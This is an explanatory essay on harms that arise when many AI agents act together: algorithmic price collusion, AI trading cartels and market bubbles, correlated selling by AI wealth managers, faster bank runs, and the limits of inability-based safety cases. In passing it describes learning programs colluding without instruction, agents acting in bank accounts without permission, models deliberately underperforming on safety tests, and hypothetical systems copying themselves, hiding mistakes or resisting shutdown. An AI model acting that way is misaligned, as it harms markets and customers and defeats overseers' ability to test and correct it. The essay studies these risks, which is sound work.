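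Errors can also compound when agents pass work to one another. Suppose 50 agents each handle one step of a task and get it right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the task succeeds only about 61 percent of the time. A checker that caught nine in ten mistakes at every step would raise this to about 95 percent. It would catch fewer if it tended to make the same mistakes as the agents, which is common even among models from different companies.

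Feedback between agents can cause failures worse than the sum of their separate mistakes. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking very high prices for a textbook about flies. Seller A's program set its price at 0.9983 times seller B's, and B's program set its price at about 1.27 times A's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and B's eventually passed $23 million. A's rule kept its price slightly below B's, and B's rule made sense if, as Eisen suspected, B didn't own the book and planned to buy A's copy when an order came in. Either program would have settled on a reasonable price at once against a rival with a fixed price.

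### How pricing programs avoid competing

Feedback between pricing programs can also keep prices moderately high for a long time, which is harder to notice. Suppose that each day, two petrol stations each choose a high or low price. If both choose high, each earns $1,000. If both choose low, each earns $600. If only one chooses low, it earns $1,500 and the other earns $200.

A station that undercuts a rival whose price never changes earns $6,000 over four days, instead of $4,000. But if the rival responds by charging the low price for the next three days, the first station earns $1,500 on the first day and $600 on each of the other three, or $3,300 in all. Both stations then do better by keeping prices high. A tester who ran one station's program against a fixed price would see it undercut and conclude that it competes vigorously.

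People usually need an agreement to sustain high prices in this way, and competition authorities look for evidence of one. A learning program may not need it. A common method is Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit each action will bring in each situation. After every action it updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit just received + expected value of the next situation)

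The weight a determines how much the latest experience counts. Programs usually discount future profits somewhat. The program mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. These random trials become rarer over time.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known test of whether pricing programs learn to collude. They had Q-learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs could see recent prices but could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, which made undercutting unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

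The programs learned very slowly. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 800 years to complete 300,000 rounds, and a real market would change in that time. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the result would depend on how well the simulation matched its real competitors.

There is also evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three other economists studied changes in the stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its cost to the station. No public list showed which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Margins didn't rise at stations without local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software, and the increase began about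 a year later.

This pattern fits programs that gradually learned not to compete, and it is hard to explain by the software managing each station better. But the researchers could not inspect the programs, and a program that matched every price cut within minutes without learning anything would also discourage undercutting. The study is therefore better evidence that prices rose than of why they rose.

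### Collusion by strategy and by poor learning

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, looked for similar behaviour in a simulated financial market. Q-learning programs played speculators who had private information about an asset's value. A speculator who knows an asset is worth more than its price wants to buy it, but heavy buying pushes up the price and leaves less profit for everyone. Speculators acting as a cartel would all trade less and earn more. The programs reached this outcome without communicating.

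Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that the programs did so in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, an unexpected price movement was a fairly reliable sign that somebody had traded too heavily. The programs learned to hold back because pushing the price past a threshold made the others trade aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits. The petrol stations responded to undercutting in a similar way.

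When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded too cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a cautious trade always earns $1, while a bold one has an equal chance of earning $7 or losing $4, for an average of $1.50. A program correctly estimates the value of a bold trade at $1.50, tries one and loses $4. If it gives half the weight to the latest result and ignores future profits, its estimate falls to −$1.25. It then prefers cautious trades, and because it rarely tries a bold one again, it may never correct the mistake. A feed that stops showing a video after a few unlucky tests has the same problem. In the market, each program's excessive caution leaves more profit for the others, so they all benefit. Goldstein's team called this "artificial stupidity".

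At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism worked well and the programs competed. Where they colluded, prices contained less information and the market was less liquid.

These two routes call for different tests. To find collusion by strategy, a tester needs to run several programs together and see what happens when one breaks the pattern. Collusion by poor learning would show up in a single program as excessive caution, but a tester looking for dangerous behaviour would probably see that as a good sign. Better learning methods might remove the second kind of collusion but leave the first in place or make it more effective.

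### What planning adds

The programs in that experiment only reacted to past outcomes. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up with programs that also predict how their actions will change the market. In October 2026, Knowledge at Wharton presented the research to a wider audience in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

The new market includes trend-followers, who buy because prices have been rising. Suppose good news raises an asset's true value from $100 to $110. The speculators buy together and push the price to $115. This rise attracts the trend-followers, who push the price to $125. The speculators then sell together, and the price falls back to $110. The trend-followers who bought near the top lose money.

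This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others, and if the bubble never becomes large, the others can do little to punish a speculator who broke the pattern. The planning programs still found a set of linked price thresholds that kept them coordinated without communicating. They destabilised the market when trend-following was strong.

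The Bank of England's financial policy committee had raised this possibility in 2025, arguing that autonomous trading programs might learn that volatility is profitable, according to Gizmodo. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues more broadly that AI agents can learn how people respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. The speculators' treatment of trend-followers is a narrow example. It also shows that ability matters, because the purely reactive programs did not produce these bubbles.

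Goldstein argues that such experiments are unusually credible because AI programs, unlike human volunteers, don't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That may be true, but real markets have many more participants than the experiments do, and those participants might stop following trends that keep losing them money. Goldstein also acknowledges that no data show which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check the results against actual trading.

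Results about Q-learning traders may not hold for agents built on language models. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of AI to simulate investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. In an interview with Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) about the study, the researchers doubted that the two would respond the same way to swing pricing, a rule that charges departing investors for the costs they impose on the rest.

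### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

A market can also become unstable because many agents respond to the same event, even if they do not respond to one another as colluding programs do. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many ordinary clients, to find out when the agents' trading would make a fall in prices worse.

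Kohli started from the real daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks, and added the price changes that the agents' own trading would cause. In the main version, agents manage 5 percent of the market. They follow formulas rather than running on language models, but how similar they are to one another is set to match measurements of real models. Each agent forms opinions about the shares and can act on new ones when its client gets in touch, which happens more often after large price movements.

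The agents also have safety rules. Half use a volatility target, which reduces a client's holdings when prices swing more than the client is meant to tolerate. If the target is 10 percent and measured volatility rises to 20 percent, the agent sells half of the shares. Three in ten agents halve a client's holdings after their value falls 15 percent from its peak. Each rule is sensible for one client, but all the agents measure volatility from the same prices with the same method, so many of them sell together.

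### About two independent investors

Kohli first calculated how independent the agents' opinions are. In the simulation, 40 percent of the variation in an agent's opinions comes from the client's own circumstances and 60 percent from the model behind the agent. Of the model's share, 48 percent is common to all providers. One provider had 80.5 percent of chatbot use in September 2026, and at the market shares of that month two randomly chosen clients would have the same provider 66 percent of the time. The correlation between two agents' opinions is therefore:

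0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

By the earlier formula, a very large number of agents with this correlation are equivalent to about two independent investors (1/0.49). If every client had a different provider, the correlation would fall only to 0.29 (0.6 × 0.48), which is equivalent to about 3.5 independent investors.

In Kohli's simulation, reliance on one provider did not make a crash worse. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading lowered the whole market in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed this loss by 0.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 percent.

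This is because the agents' opinions are mostly about which shares to prefer. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's, so when agents agree, they move individual share prices without much net selling of the market. The safety rules cause net selling because they require agents to hold fewer shares of every kind. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' loss was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the adviser's.

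Provider concentration did matter when one provider made a mistake. Kohli simulated five days of false pessimism in one provider's model. The market fell by up to 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of clients, but by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. If all the providers made the same mistake, the number of providers made little difference. The result that diversification doesn't help therefore applies to ordinary disagreements about which shares to buy, not to a model that wrongly advises all its clients to sell.

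### Scale and safeguards

The loss grew roughly with the square root of the share of the market that agents managed, so quadrupling that share would about double the loss. The loss was 0.62 percent of the market's value when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent.

Much of that pattern comes from Kohli's assumption, based on evidence from real markets, that the effect of an order on prices grows with the square root of its size. When the effect was instead proportional to size and every agent used safety rules, the loss more than tripled, from 3.08 percent to 10.52 percent, as the agents' share quadrupled from 5 to 20 percent.

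Even then, there was little sign of a runaway cascade. Kohli estimated the strength of the feedback between falling prices and further selling at 0.06, where 1 would mean selling could sustain itself. Most of the damage came from agents responding together to the same outside event.

The remedies that worked made those responses less simultaneous:

| Change to the simulated market | Change in the loss |
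|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | None detectable |
| Opinions tailored much more to each client | 6% larger |
| Large random differences added to each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different settings for each client's safety rules | 52% smaller |
| Limit on the agents' total trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
| Spread trades, different settings and the trading limit together | 63% smaller |

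The combination had no measurable cost to clients. It reduced the loss by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions about factors such as how quickly markets recover from large orders.

The best remedy depended on the rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut the loss by 65 percent. Spreading out trades worked less well because it doesn't change the signal that makes all the agents sell. When every agent instead cut holdings after a 15 percent loss, spreading trades over five days reduced the market's fall by 34 percent, while varying the settings had no clear effect.

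A supervisor watching only ordinary volatility could easily miss the danger. Agents managing 15 percent of the market raised it only from 19.5 to 19.7 percent a year. But when Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 percent of the market, they deepened a fall of about 40 percent by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, the agents sold early and bought back before the lowest point, so the final fall was no worse.

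The simulation gives good reason to pay attention to selling rules, but the 63 percent shouldn't be read as a forecast. Kohli notes that data on such agents don't yet exist at scale. The share of agents using each safety rule is an assumption about products that firms are still designing. Nobody in the simulation trades against the agents, whereas real investors might buy what the agents sell too cheaply, or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, likewise argue that AI could destabilise the financial system or steady it, depending on how everyone responds.

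### What financial firms have deployed

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), released on 26 October, is the fourth survey of the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, 80 percent of the firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make its own trading decisions.

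About 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2 percent is about two firms, and the answers were self-reported. By contrast, CIO Dive reports that a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those gave them autonomy. Different definitions of autonomy probably explain much of the gap. An agent that files documents without asking anyone has some autonomy, but few people would call it highly autonomous. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that firms mostly use AI for internal work such as process automation, which supports the lower estimate.

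Firms' reliance on the same suppliers is further along. According to 凤凰网, outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of firms' reported cloud and computing arrangements. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's could therefore disrupt many firms at once, even if a person approves every trade.

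The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and interactions within groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported the Bank's concern that agents at different institutions could respond to similar information and so amplify volatility and shortages of cash. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's financial policy committee, also warned that trading agents might collude.

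These are warnings about possible failures, which the Bank of England has been studying with simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was testing for herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, and working with counterparts abroad on trading agents. The Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and that its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

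### Faster bank runs

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described another route to instability in a speech on 16 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he was worried about agents that automatically move their customers' deposits when they notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank. He said that few traders yet used generative AI to trade autonomously. But major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable permission, or without confirmation that the actions matched the customer's instructions. This is one of the few reports from real use, though it concerns unauthorised access, not a bank run.

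Bank runs can be fast without AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. Agents could make runs even faster and draw in customers who would otherwise never have noticed the trouble.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits and $1.5 billion in cash, and agents manage a fifth of the deposits. If every agent moves its customer's money when the bank's share price falls by 10 percent, $2 billion leaves at once and the bank runs out of cash. A test of one agent would show only a small transfer that its customer would want, so it would miss the run on the bank.

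If the agents' thresholds are instead spread evenly between 5 and 25 percent, a 10 percent fall moves only a quarter of the money, or $500 million, and the bank survives. This is similar to Kohli's remedy of varying the safety rules. But if news of the withdrawals pushes the share price down another 5 points, another quarter of the money leaves, and so on until all $2 billion is gone. Watts found the same weakness in networks with varied thresholds. Varied thresholds would still give the bank time to borrow if the steps were hours apart rather than seconds.

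## Does a ceiling on each model's capability limit these harms?

Developers often rely on tests for dangerous abilities to decide that a model is safe to release. This is often good reasoning when a single copy would have to do the damage. It is much weaker for harms that many systems cause together, because these depend on facts about the deployment that no test of the model measures. For example, an AI agent needs hardly any skill to take part in a bank run, so a test for dangerous abilities would not flag it.

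### The inability argument

The formal version of this reasoning is the inability argument, a safety case resting on the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares it to claiming that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant, who couldn't steal it even if nobody guarded it, rather than because the robber is honest or in jail. Similarly, the developer claims that its system would be harmless without any restrictions and in anybody's hands.

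The argument has six steps:

1. A red team, a group that plays the part of an attacker, lists ways in which people or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome. For example, the AI might earn enough money online to pay for its own computers and spread.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes that the AI could manage if it were able to carry out the plan. One might be to open an account on a website for paid piecework.
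3. The AI fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer trains it on examples of people completing them.
4. This training would have brought out the ability if the AI had it.
5. The AI will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at thinking of harmful plans as the users and the AI are.

The last step is hard to establish, because any red team will miss something, and users may get more out of a model by connecting it to other software in ways the testers didn't try. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, which developers can show by testing easier versions of each task. If the AI fails even those, a new way of using it probably won't make it dangerous. Their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

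Clymer and colleagues expected the inability argument to stop working for AI that could do half of all paid mental work, since such AI would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. In March 2024, they thought existing systems fell far short of this. By October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) had reported in *Ecology of AI Agents* that AI agents could carry out real cyberattacks. Developers can now make the inability argument most convincingly for smaller and older models, which are also the cheapest to run in large numbers.

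*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument for cyberattacks. It breaks down the claim that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one, somebody with technical knowledge but no security training uses the AI model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a contestant proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. The AI model passes if it can't raise the novice's performance to that of an apprentice in cybersecurity.

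The template also lists reasons why each claim might be false. For example, developers have an incentive to choose tasks their model does badly, and a model might deliberately underperform. Writing these objections down lets outsiders see where the argument is weakest.

### From listed dangers to unlisted ones

The template by Goemans and colleagues separates familiar kinds of cyberattack from new ones. Evaluators can list the familiar kinds and test for them, but for the new kinds the template relies on watching for attacks after release and withdrawing the model if necessary. It therefore doesn't rely only on showing that a model is unable to carry out attacks.

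A more ambitious argument would use a model's weakness to rule out even dangers that nobody has listed. Catastrophes are difficult to cause, so a model that fails at even easy versions of difficult tasks can't cause one by any route. Neither paper goes that far, but both contain weaker versions of this reasoning. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the "easiest" risk models, and infer that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. The margin of safety is a similar idea.

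This argument fails at its first premise, because catastrophes don't have to be difficult to cause. CrowdStrike's software crashed 8.5 million computers by trying to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The argument would be very valuable if it worked, because nobody can be sure that a list of hazards is complete, and Goemans and colleagues call that uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

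When harm adds up over many systems, the total depends little on how difficult each action is. Suppose a company runs 200,000 copies of a customer service assistant, each of which deals with 100 customers a day and can approve refunds of up to $50. If a bad update makes them approve every request at the maximum, they can give away 200,000 × 100 × $50, or $1 billion, in a day. The maximum would be the same for an assistant that could also write software as for one that could barely read, and a limit of $5 million a day on total refunds would restrict both equally.

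A ceiling on capability doesn't directly determine any of the factors behind this kind of harm. How many copies run and how often they act depend largely on demand and price. Customers decide what authority to give the copies and what to connect them to. Correlation among copies depends partly on how many customers choose the same supplier. Customers make most of these choices after the developer has finished testing, and they can change them without changing the model.

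Both papers partly recognise this. Clymer and colleagues say that safety arguments are much easier to apply to individual systems than to large collections, and they treat interactions as a separate part of a safety case for a whole deployment. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues includes a side-claim that risks from different areas, each acceptable alone, are still acceptable together, but leaves developers to support it with outside assessments or a hazard analysis. They also call for a new framework to cover AI that makes attacks larger or more frequent, as well as AI that makes attackers more skilled.

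### When the inference holds

A weak model can cause only limited harm if the number of copies and each copy's authority are capped, the copies fail independently, and people can notice and reverse the damage faster than it grows.

In the earlier fleet of 10,000 copies, each copy fails on one day in 1,000. Suppose each copy can do at most $1,000 of damage a day and staff undo the damage every evening. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail on a typical day and do at most about $10,000 of damage in total.

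If a shared fault makes all the copies fail at once, the damage is $10 million in a day. If the copies fail independently but each can spend $1 million, the damage averages $10 million a day. If the original limits hold but nobody can undo the damage, it accumulates at about $3.7 million a year. So the cap limits the damage on the worst possible day, independent failures make that day very unlikely, and undoing damage keeps ordinary daily losses from accumulating.

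At least one condition was missing in each of the earlier cases:

| Case | What was missing |
|---|---|
| 2010 flash crash | The selling program had no price limit, and many firms withdrew together |
| Knight Capital | No enforced limit stopped the router, which traded faster than staff could find the fault |
| CrowdStrike | Millions of machines received the same faulty file |
| Amazon outage | Other services depended on one database, and their failures outlasted its repair |
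| Shared hiring models | Different firms' models tended to make the same mistakes |
| Recommender systems | One program influenced millions of people in the same direction |
| Automated fraud | Cheap attempts weakened the limit on their number |
| Robodebt | One wrong rule applied to everyone, and the government took four years to stop it |
| Michigan's fraud system | The computer issued accusations faster than judges could hear appeals |
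| Simulated wealth managers | Similar safety rules made many agents sell together |

Fraud losses add up to an enormous total even though each victim's loss is largely independent of the others. Recommender systems are the most doubtful example, because the experiments found small effects and nobody has measured how much harm the ranking did.

A model's capability affects whether the three conditions last, though it isn't one of them. A very capable system might get around a spending limit, make more copies of itself or hide a mistake until nobody could reverse it. A ceiling makes these failures less likely, so it helps keep the other limits in place, but it can't replace them.

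### The case for ceilings

The best reason to want a ceiling is that some harms, such as designing a new kind of weapon or deceiving an organisation for months, take a long series of difficult steps. A million systems that can't do one of those steps get no further than a single system.

Clymer and colleagues discuss a simple formula that makes this precise. If each of n copies has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe by itself, the chance that at least one does so is:

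1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a single copy causes the harm is exactly zero, the probability that at least one copy does is also zero, however many copies there are. But tests can show only that p is small. If p is one in a million and a million copies act independently, the chance that at least one causes the harm is about 63 percent.

Clymer and colleagues consider the formula naive, partly because developers would react to failed attempts. Suppose a developer shuts down every copy as soon as it detects one attempt, and each attempt is ten times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is 1/(10 + 1), or about 9 percent, no matter how many copies are running. With an even weaker model, whose attempts nearly always failed, the chance would be close to zero.

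This is a good defence of ceilings for harms that require a difficult attempt, but not for aggregate hazards, where there may be no attempt to catch. Every refund in the earlier example looks like ordinary business, and so did each Robodebt letter. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that models developers judge safe individually may be able to do more in combination, and a simple mathematical model by Crawley and Tanaka suggests the same.

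A second defence is that weak systems don't resist shutdown. Staff could have disconnected Knight's router as soon as they decided to. This is an advantage over a system that might copy itself elsewhere or argue for its own survival.

But people can be slow to shut a system down, even when it does nothing to protect itself. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the losses grew, and the government kept the Robodebt program going for years.

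People sometimes have good reasons to hesitate before shutting a system down. Clymer and colleagues imagine AI systems threatening to stop work after hospitals, power grids and food suppliers have come to depend on them. That dependence would be a problem even if the systems had no goals. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program sends one patient in 1,000 to the wrong clinic, but the hospital would have to cancel a third of its appointments without it. Staff might reasonably leave the program running while they tried to fix it, and if that took a year, thousands of patients could go to the wrong clinic.

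Defenders of ceilings can also point out that people usually trust weak systems with less. The Bank of England's survey is consistent with this, since very few financial firms gave their agents much autonomy. But people's caution seems to depend on how unpredictable a system looks, and simple programs look predictable. Michigan let its software accuse people of fraud, for example, and Knight's router could trade with the firm's money.

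Low cost also encourages wide use. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the strongest models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. A finding that a model is weak may encourage wide use further, since plans like Shah and colleagues' would then require no special safeguards against misuse. Suppose a company allows 1,000 copies of a strong model to spend $100 each without approval. Because a weak model seems safer, the company replaces them with a million copies of one and keeps the same limit. The amount at risk rises from $100,000 to $100 million.

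### Does greater capability help?

Greater capability might prevent aggregate harm, even if low capability doesn't. It could have stopped Knight's router, and a better welfare program might have detected that averaging income gives absurd results. The evidence for this view is mixed.

Better models make fewer mistakes on tests but aren't always dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their measures included whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with faults in its tools, and whether its confidence matches its performance.

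Making an agent more consistent can also make failures more correlated when many copies of it are deployed. Suppose two agents each succeed 90 percent of the time. The first fails at random, while the second always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on a tenth kind. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by doubling the success rate on each task, subtracting one and squaring the result. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1, the maximum. A single user would probably prefer the second, because they can learn which tasks to avoid. But if 1,000 copies of each agent receive the same task, about 100 copies of the first will fail, while the copies of the second will either all succeed or all fail.

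Mistakes may also become more alike across models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same with a different measure. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy, so a similar model is a poor choice of checker.

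Spiro suggests that models may share mistakes because they have similar designs and learn from much of the same internet text and similar human feedback. These causes may persist as models improve. However, in their adjustment, Goel and colleagues treat an independent model's mistakes as if they fell on random questions. Jo and colleagues' objection therefore applies, because capable models may share mistakes simply by failing on the same hard questions.

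Models whose mistakes are more alike can still do less harm if they make fewer mistakes. If two models each have an error rate p, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is p² + r × p × (1 − p). Suppose the error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance that both are wrong falls from 3.7 percent to 1.2 percent. But when one model is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too rises from 37 percent to 61 percent, so using one to check the other is less effective. And if a company responds to the lower error rate by running ten times as many copies, it gets twice as many errors as before.

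Greater ability can worsen collective outcomes when agents compete. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents share a resource of limited capacity, which might represent charging points or a wireless channel. In each round, every agent decided whether to use the resource without knowing how many agents it could serve. The more sophisticated groups contained different language models that adjusted their behaviour after each round. These groups rarely overloaded the resource when it could serve most of the agents, but they overloaded it more than the simplest group did when it could serve fewer than about half.

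The difference was largest when the resource could serve only one agent. The most sophisticated group then overloaded it in about 92 percent of rounds, while the simplest group would do so in about 26 percent. But the comparison favours the simple agents. Johnson set each one's chance of using the resource to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so they benefited from information the others lacked. The experiment is better evidence that a well-chosen rule can beat learning than that intelligence is harmful. The language models were also tiny, although Johnson reports that larger commercial models did worse in the same game.

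Other experiments use public goods games. Suppose four players have $10 each and can pay money into a pot, which the organiser doubles and shares equally. If everyone pays in all their money, each ends up with $20. If one player keeps the $10 while the others pay in theirs, that player ends up with $25 and the others with $15. If nobody pays in, each still has $10.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that language models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation in such games, while ordinary models did better. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary model, earned more than groups of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. In mixed groups, o1 earned more by taking advantage of GPT-4o's cooperation. But in GovSim, an earlier experiment on sharing a common resource, the smaller, less able models did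 worse because they often overused the resource. All these models are now old, and few real deployments resemble such simple games.

Greater capability therefore helps when the harm comes from mistakes that a better system would avoid or notice, but it can make matters worse when the harm comes from each agent pursuing its own advantage, as with the planning programs that learned to create market bubbles. A developer usually can't tell from the model alone which of these situations its customers will create.

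### Where researchers disagree

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions about a model cannot be answered without specifying how and where people will use it. Their main example is a phishing e-mail, which may look exactly like an ordinary message about a deadline. The dangerous part is the link or attachment, which the model writing the message has no access to. A model could refuse to write all phishing e-mails only by refusing to write any e-mails. They conclude that the main defences, such as spam filters and lists of dangerous web addresses, have to be outside the model.

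Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to other failures. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however people use it, such as sexual images of children. But their point about e-mail applies to ceilings too. A ceiling low enough to stop models from writing phishing e-mails would also stop them from writing ordinary ones. Robodebt relied on dividing a year's income by 26, so a ceiling would have had to rule out that calculation to prevent it.

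The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the way people deploy it. This seems right and compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. A capability ceiling is a sensible measure against harms that require a highly capable model, but a poor one against harms that software as simple as a spreadsheet could cause.

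Other writers accept that weak systems can do a lot of damage but doubt that the damage could be permanent. Kasirzadeh describes this as the conventional view of existential risk and associates it with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who focus on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Bostrom argues that such a system would have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown whatever its final goal was. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends the concern to systems that are extremely powerful at a narrower range of tasks. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has also distinguished existential risk from the social harms of present AI.

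A good argument for this view is that a loss usually becomes permanent only if something keeps preventing recovery, which a capable adversary could do and a faulty program could not. The earlier cases fit this argument, since the stock market rebounded, CrowdStrike's customers got their computers working again and Australia cancelled the false debts. But these recoveries depended on courts, engineers and investors who were unharmed. They don't show what would happen if many such failures occurred at once in a society that had already lost much of its ability to repair them.

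Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without a single decisive event or a superintelligence. This possibility would make a ceiling on each model's capability much less reassuring, but the thought experiment that illustrates it does not clearly show weak systems causing a collapse. In it, by 2040 AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and is helping small laboratories develop deadlier pathogens. A strict ceiling might prevent both, so the scenario does not show that a catastrophe could happen without capable AI.

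Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Wages account for about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending for about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, and a government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to resist. People could eventually lose control of their future without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a plot by AI systems.

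The argument still assumes that machines become better than people at almost every job, so it would not apply if a general ceiling kept AI below that level. Developers usually test for much narrower ceilings. A model that could replace every bookkeeper in the world might be useless for making weapons or breaking into networks, and so would pass those tests. Kulveit and colleagues add that making each system do what its designer intends would not be enough either, because the harm comes from changes in whole institutions.

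The sociologist Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would restrain them. People organise, protest and fight over new technologies, and societies rarely slide towards disaster without serious opposition. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends. Opposition to Robodebt did succeed, although it took years. Jedlička still doesn't expect a smooth transition, and suggests that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself cause abrupt disruption.

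### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. In late 2025 they ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 percent for the concentration of power and 16.6 percent for competition between developers. These four risks and false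 information were the five that the experts rated most severe.

The list therefore mixes dangers that a ceiling might reduce with others that depend on how companies and governments behave. The experts also estimated the risks in a future with practical, cost-effective safeguards. Every estimate fell, but all 24 stayed above 5 percent and five stayed above 10 percent. Those five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

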